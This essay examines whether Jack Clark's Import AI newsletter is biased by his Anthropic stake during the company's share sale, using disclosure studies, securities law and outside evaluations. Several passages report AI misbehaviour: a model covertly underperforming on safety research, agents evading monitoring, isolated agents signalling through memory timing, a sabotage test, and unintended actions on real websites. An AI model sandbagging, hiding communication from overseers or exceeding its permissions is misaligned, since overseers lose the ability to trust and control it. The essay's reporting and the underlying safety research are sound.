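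A prospectus exists to warn investors, so some of this is to be expected. It's more striking that Heaven and Mowshowitz, writing two days apart, criticized the same filing for opposite reasons. Heaven thought the company had put science fiction into a legal document, while Mowshowitz thought it had left out most of the danger.

Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, criticizes Anthropic's leaders personally in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and then said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Clark was blunter about extinction in his Oxford lecture.

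If Clark writes to advertise Anthropic's power, Import AI should dwell on frightening results, especially Claude's, but if he writes to keep investors and regulators calm, it should omit or soften them. A critic who makes both accusations, counting frightening items as marketing and reassuring ones as a cover-up, has a theory that no issue of the newsletter could contradict.

Both charges could still be partly right. Anthropic might sound dramatic in public and calm in a prospectus. Or it might overstate what its models can do and understate how likely they are to cause a disaster. Doing both would suit a company selling AI better than doing either alone, because customers want a product that is very powerful and under control. So it makes sense to check Clark's claims about capability and danger separately.

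### How a sincere writer can be biased

All of this can happen without anyone lying. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Someone who is sure that the world is safer with their company in front will see whatever keeps it there as a safety measure.

An item in issue 431 shows how this might affect a newsletter. Researchers had found that AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could slip past the software companies use to screen DNA orders. Clark summarised the paper at length, then predicted that someone would have to build the biggest AI model in the world to check the orders. He wrote that the answer to a bad guy with an AI gun is sometimes "a good guy with an even bigger AI gun". He may be right, but this is a natural conclusion for someone whose company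 builds very big models and thinks of itself as the good guy. It also goes well beyond the passage he quoted from the researchers, who said that screening by DNA sequence alone probably won't be enough.

Mentioning his stake every time might not help, judging by the best-known experiment on disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers guess how much money was in jars of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance, and paid them more for closer guesses. Each received advice from another volunteer who had examined the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this.

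Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested $16.48 a jar on average. Those with a conflict suggested $20.16 when the guesser didn't know about it and $24.16 when the guesser did. The guesses averaged $14.21, $16.81 and $18.14 respectively. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.70 more than those who didn't, but the advice they received was $4 higher, and they earned less. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the discount, or because the warning made them feel entitled to.

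The experiment applies only partly to Import AI. Like the advisers, Clark knows more than his readers, and they don't know how much to discount what he writes. But the advisers were strangers who would never meet the guessers again, and they earned money directly for each exaggeration. Clark has written for many of the same people for ten years, and most items link to a paper they can read. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem, but it doesn't show that Clark would write worse if he disclosed more.

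Disclosure did help in later experiments by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), reported in *Nothing to Declare*. Advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to refuse it when they knew the people they advised would hear about it, apparently because they didn't want to look biased. This works only for conflicts that a person can refuse. Clark can't refuse his without leaving the company and giving up his shares, but he can avoid smaller ones, such as reviewing Anthropic's own products.

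Stock analysts are a closer comparison than volunteers with jars, because they publish under their own names and have reputations to lose. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, comparing analysts at the banks that managed each share sale with analysts at other firms. In the month after analysts were first free to comment, those at the managing banks issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than those at other firms. The shares they recommended then did worse than those recommended by the other analysts.

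The analysts needn't have been dishonest. A company may choose a bank because the bank's people already admire it, much as Anthropic attracts employees who believe in its mission. Unlike the analysts, Clark doesn't tell readers to buy anything and writes mostly about other organisations, and readers can't check a share price a year later to see whether he was too kind. But Clark owns a large stake in Anthropic, whereas the analysts' banks earned fees from the companies the analysts rated. Investors could easily find out which bank had managed a share sale, and share prices did react less to its analysts' advice, but Michaely and Womack found that investors still didn't discount that advice enough.

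## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Clark's admirers and critics mostly argue about whether he means what he writes. People who read Import AI to learn about AI also have to consider whether he would make the same claims whatever happened. If he would, they learn little from those claims, even if he is sincere and right.

### Would he have said it anyway?

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader gives a claim that AI is progressing very fast in some field a 30% chance of being true before considering who made it. Suppose also that the writer would make such a claim 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. In 100 cases, the claim would be true in 30, and the writer would make it in 27 of those. It would be false in 70, and he would make it in 14 of those. He would be right in 27 of the 41 cases where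 he made the claim, so the reader should raise the chance to about 66%.

Suppose a more excitable writer would make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The same calculation gives about a 34% chance that the claim is true, so the reader has learned almost nothing, even though the writer may sincerely believe it.

Clark is probably a more excitable writer than his admirers would like. In August 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic, he told a colleague that AI was more important than anything else. This is good evidence that he doesn't say such things for the money. But it also suggests that he would be saying them in 2026 even if AI had progressed much more slowly, which makes his excitement a poor guide to how fast AI is progressing.

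Most of the newsletter is more informative than this because it consists of other people's measurements. A ProgramBench score, for example, doesn't depend on Clark's mood. He could still mislead readers by choosing only the results that rose fastest, but he also prints results that point the other way. In *Import AI 473*, he gave a long summary of a paper by the researcher Toby Ord, who argues that AI systems improving themselves would run into limits, such as the time needed to train each new generation, which can't shrink to nothing.

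Clark's comments seem to change less with the evidence than his summaries do. In *Import AI 476*, published on 12 October, Clark (2026) covered Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of what people can infer from pictures and videos, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1% and the best model scored 53.6%. Clark reported the gap plainly and put it in the headline. He then wrote that it was "more interesting" how well language models did at a task that many people thought would need a different kind of AI. His point is reasonable, but he could have made it about almost any score.

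Five days later Clark told his IMF audience that they could pick any part of science, look for a test, and find sudden and steep gains. He didn't mention Humanity's Sixth Sense, which tests everyday scenes rather than science. The omission didn't make him inconsistent, but the finance officials heard a more uniform account of AI progress than his subscribers had.

### How ten issues treat Anthropic and its rivals

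Issues 473 to 482 ran from late September to 23 November 2026. They contain 44 items, excluding the fiction, the IMF lecture and a notice about a public conversation with the novelist Robin Sloan.

None of the 44 items is mainly about an Anthropic announcement. Nine are about announcements or research from rival developers: four from Google and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Reflection and Zhipu. But Anthropic or its models come up in 15 items, usually because someone tested Claude, and OpenAI or its models come up in 13.

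No item has a disclosure beside it, so readers have only the general notice on Clark's About page. The quantum proof in issue 480 is the obvious case, but others matter as much. Clark's item on Huawei's chips in issue 482 touches on export controls, which Anthropic lobbies on. In issue 475, he reported a poll about voluntary commitments AI companies made to the Trump administration. He named Anthropic as one of the companies but did not say it was his own.

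In the poll of 2,498 Americans, 61% said the commitments were not enough. Clark wrote that the gap between what voters want and what politicians are doing was "inherently unstable". He would have had little reason to include the poll if he were using the newsletter to defend Anthropic's agreements.

Eight of the items compare leading models on a test of ability and say which did best. Claude models came first in five, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first in two, including the test of real-time tasks in issue 479, and the two companies' models tied for first in the other. This is weak evidence of favouritism. If each company were equally likely to win each of the seven tests without a tie, Claude would win at least five about 23% of the time. Claude may also have been better at the kinds of work Clark follows. The best story in his IMF lecture was about the rival model Astra, which scored 49 out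 of 50 on a set of unpublished physics problems after correctly identifying errors in some of the experts' own answers.

In his headlines, Clark presented both of the tests that Astra won as evidence of what AI can't do, and all five that Claude won as evidence of progress. When Astra passed 36% of the real-time tasks, the headline was "LLMs are very bad at low-latency tasks". When Claude fully rebuilt 18.5% of the programs in ProgramBench, the headline was "Agents can build programs from scratch". In issue 475, a Claude model passed 45.3% of a set of laboratory tasks, and Clark's headline was that AI systems can already operate some partly automated labs.

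If the headlines had nothing to do with the winner, there would be a 1 in 21 chance that the two gloomy ones matched Astra's two wins. However, anyone who searches ten issues for patterns will find some by chance, and each headline has a decent explanation. Scores on ProgramBench had risen quickly, while people do far better than Astra on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Checking the next ten issues, or the previous fifty, would help test whether the pattern holds.

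### What the ten issues leave out

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

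Neither story appears in the ten issues. Coxon may have resigned just before the earliest of them, and Clark rarely covers people changing jobs. Subject matter is a weaker excuse for omitting the report on Claude's behaviour. Clark did report Claude behaving badly in an experiment, the sabotage test in *Import AI 481*, and readers of a newsletter that warns about autonomous agents would presumably also want to know about the real websites.

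But omissions like these mean little unless Clark treats Anthropic's rivals differently, and he also left out two comparable stories about OpenAI. On 22 October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. On 4 November OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that Astra did worse work, without saying so, when a task was framed as safety research. It completed about 10% of the graded items, against about 16% when the same kind of work was framed as improving AI's capabilities. Either story would have embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

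Clark did cover one of OpenAI's security problems in issue 478. He described how OpenAI had set its agents to attack its own controls, and how two agents that were supposed to be isolated sent each other messages through the timing of a processor's memory. Anthropic had disclosed something fairly similar about Claude two weeks earlier, so in this case he reported a rival's admission and not his own company's. But he called OpenAI's account "a nice post" and treated it as a lesson about how hard agents are to contain, without using it to criticize OpenAI.

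Two stories about each company are too few for the comparison to show much. If Clark normally covered half of all such stories about OpenAI, there would still be a one-in-four chance that he covered neither of these two. The ten issues are good evidence against the crudest charge, that Import AI exists to promote Anthropic, because a promotional newsletter would carry the company's own announcements. They can't show whether Clark avoids bad news about Anthropic, avoids all news about Anthropic, or just prefers to write about papers.

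Clark's most important omission is a different METR report, published on 5 November, which assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Clark had spent much of the year arguing that AI would soon build itself, and the report was the best outside evidence so far on whether that had begun at his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, made it one of the week's three big stories and also covered Astra's underperformance. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, wrote that the report had set off fears of imminent catastrophe in AI policy circles. Clark covered smaller topics, such as a system that measures cucumbers, in the three issues he published between 9 and 23 November, but did not mention the report in any of them.

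Neither of the usual accusations explains this very well, and a simpler explanation is that Anthropic was about to sell shares. Someone advertising Anthropic's power would have seized on the report. Ignoring it is consistent with hiding the danger, but a person doing that would be unlikely to have written in October that AI might be able to improve itself without people by 2027.

### What the law discourages

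US securities law restricts what a company and its leaders can say around a share sale, so that investors rely on the prospectus, which carries legal liability for mistakes, rather than on publicity. A company generally may not offer shares to the public before it files its registration documents, and after filing it may make written offers only in approved forms. The regulator interprets "offer" to include interviews and articles that stir up interest in the shares. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's share sale in 2004, Google added the text to its prospectus. A company that breaks these rules risks a delay to its sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

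An exception covers factual business information that a company regularly publishes for customers and others who aren't reading as investors. A weekly newsletter that began in 2016 probably counts as routine, but the exception doesn't cover forecasts, which are a large part of what Clark writes. Lawyers usually advise executives to stay careful until 25 days after trading begins. For Anthropic that is 14 December, so issues 478 to 482 came out while a cautious lawyer would have wanted Clark to say nothing new about the company. None of the ten issues mentions the share sale.

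Securities law doesn't explain everything. It did not stop Clark from telling the IMF how much code Anthropic's researchers produce, nine days before the company made its S-1 public. It also gives him no obvious reason to leave out OpenAI's troubles, although a lawyer might advise against criticizing a competitor during a share sale. And because companies have to tell investors about important risks, the law moves some bad news into the prospectus rather than suppressing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, found one of the most alarming statements of the autumn in an amended S-1, where Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Securities lawyers account for some of the calm tone in the rest of the filing.

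Now that Anthropic is a public company, its senior officials can't give important unpublished facts about it to selected investors, and anyone who misleads the market about its shares can face a fraud claim. An essay that paying subscribers get early would be a bad place for Clark to reveal anything about Anthropic's next model.

### Other insiders who wrote or spoke

Clark's job is unusually secure, so other employees' experiences are better evidence about AI companies than about him. They still show what kinds of statements cause trouble.

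Miles Brundage, who worked with Clark at OpenAI, was the company's senior adviser on preparing for highly capable AI until he left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's publication policies. He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that he had tried to be impartial but was sure he hadn't entirely succeeded, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry.

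When Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025, he came closer than Brundage had to accusing the company of suppressing particular work. Zeff (2025) reports in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* that Cunningham's parting message to colleagues described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Zeff's other sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do. OpenAI said that the team does rigorous research and that the team's scope had grown. Clark will face the same tension at the Anthropic Institute, but as the person who decides what to publish.

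Joe Carlsmith's experience looks much more encouraging. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher announced that he was joining the company to help shape Claude's character. He also gave a double-digit probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future, and he thought that no AI company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Few industries would welcome a new employee who published this. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and he still works there.

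But Carlsmith and Hubinger were giving opinions about the whole industry's future. Anthropic's leaders say similar things, so these statements do the company little harm. An employee who published an unflattering fact about a particular model, or about how the company handled a safety problem, would test its tolerance much better.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 involved information of this kind. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak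 said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can break a real rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more readily against people who annoy it. Who is right matters less for the effect on their colleagues. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who aren't sure what the rules allow will probably say much less than they are permitted to.

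These cases suggest that employees have much more freedom to be gloomy about AI than to discuss specifics about their employer. Clark's newsletter fits this pattern, even though nobody is likely to fire him. The cases don't show that Anthropic is more tolerant than OpenAI, because three of the four come from OpenAI, and people who leave or lose their jobs attract more attention than those who publish without trouble.

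### Outside evaluators with inside access

An outside evaluator with access to a company's data could supply the specific facts that employees can't. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best example so far.

METR used internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on tasks with a clear measure of success. It found that they were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

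So Clark was right about the direction. METR's finding also reduces the need to explain his June paper with Favaro as promotion for a share sale. But Clark's figures for code, eight times as much in June and almost 10 times in October, are far above METR's estimate of about two. The figures don't conflict, because they measure different things, but METR's is the better one for judging how much faster AI is improving.

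METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that the report understated the acceleration. This finding counts against the view that Anthropic always exaggerates. It is also the sort of finding an insider's newsletter is least likely to include, and METR published it in the same month that Anthropic sold its shares. On 10 November, Anthropic said in another amendment to its S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so it is unclear how far the company accepts METR's account of what has already happened.

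METR also does well on the question of whether it would have said the same thing anyway. In 2025 Becker and colleagues at METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence about their effect today. But because METR published a slowdown when it found one, its later finding of a speed-up is more informative. The programmers' misjudgement is also a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask staff how much AI has helped them, including Anthropic's.

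METR's independence has limits too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Readers have to trust METR's description of evidence they can't see, as they do with Clark, although METR, unlike Clark, doesn't own 239 million shares. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see anything, and a company that disliked a report could refuse the next request. Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them frankly, so the dispute over Korbak's dismissal matters beyond OpenAI.

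The arrangements for evaluators inside labs are still changing. In November OpenAI brought in "somewhat embedded evaluators", as Mowshowitz (2026) called them in *AI #195*. Hashim and colleagues reported that California's new AI safety proposals include independent monitors inside the labs. If the state adopts the proposals and gives the monitors the power to publish, evaluators there would no longer have to rely on the labs to invite them.
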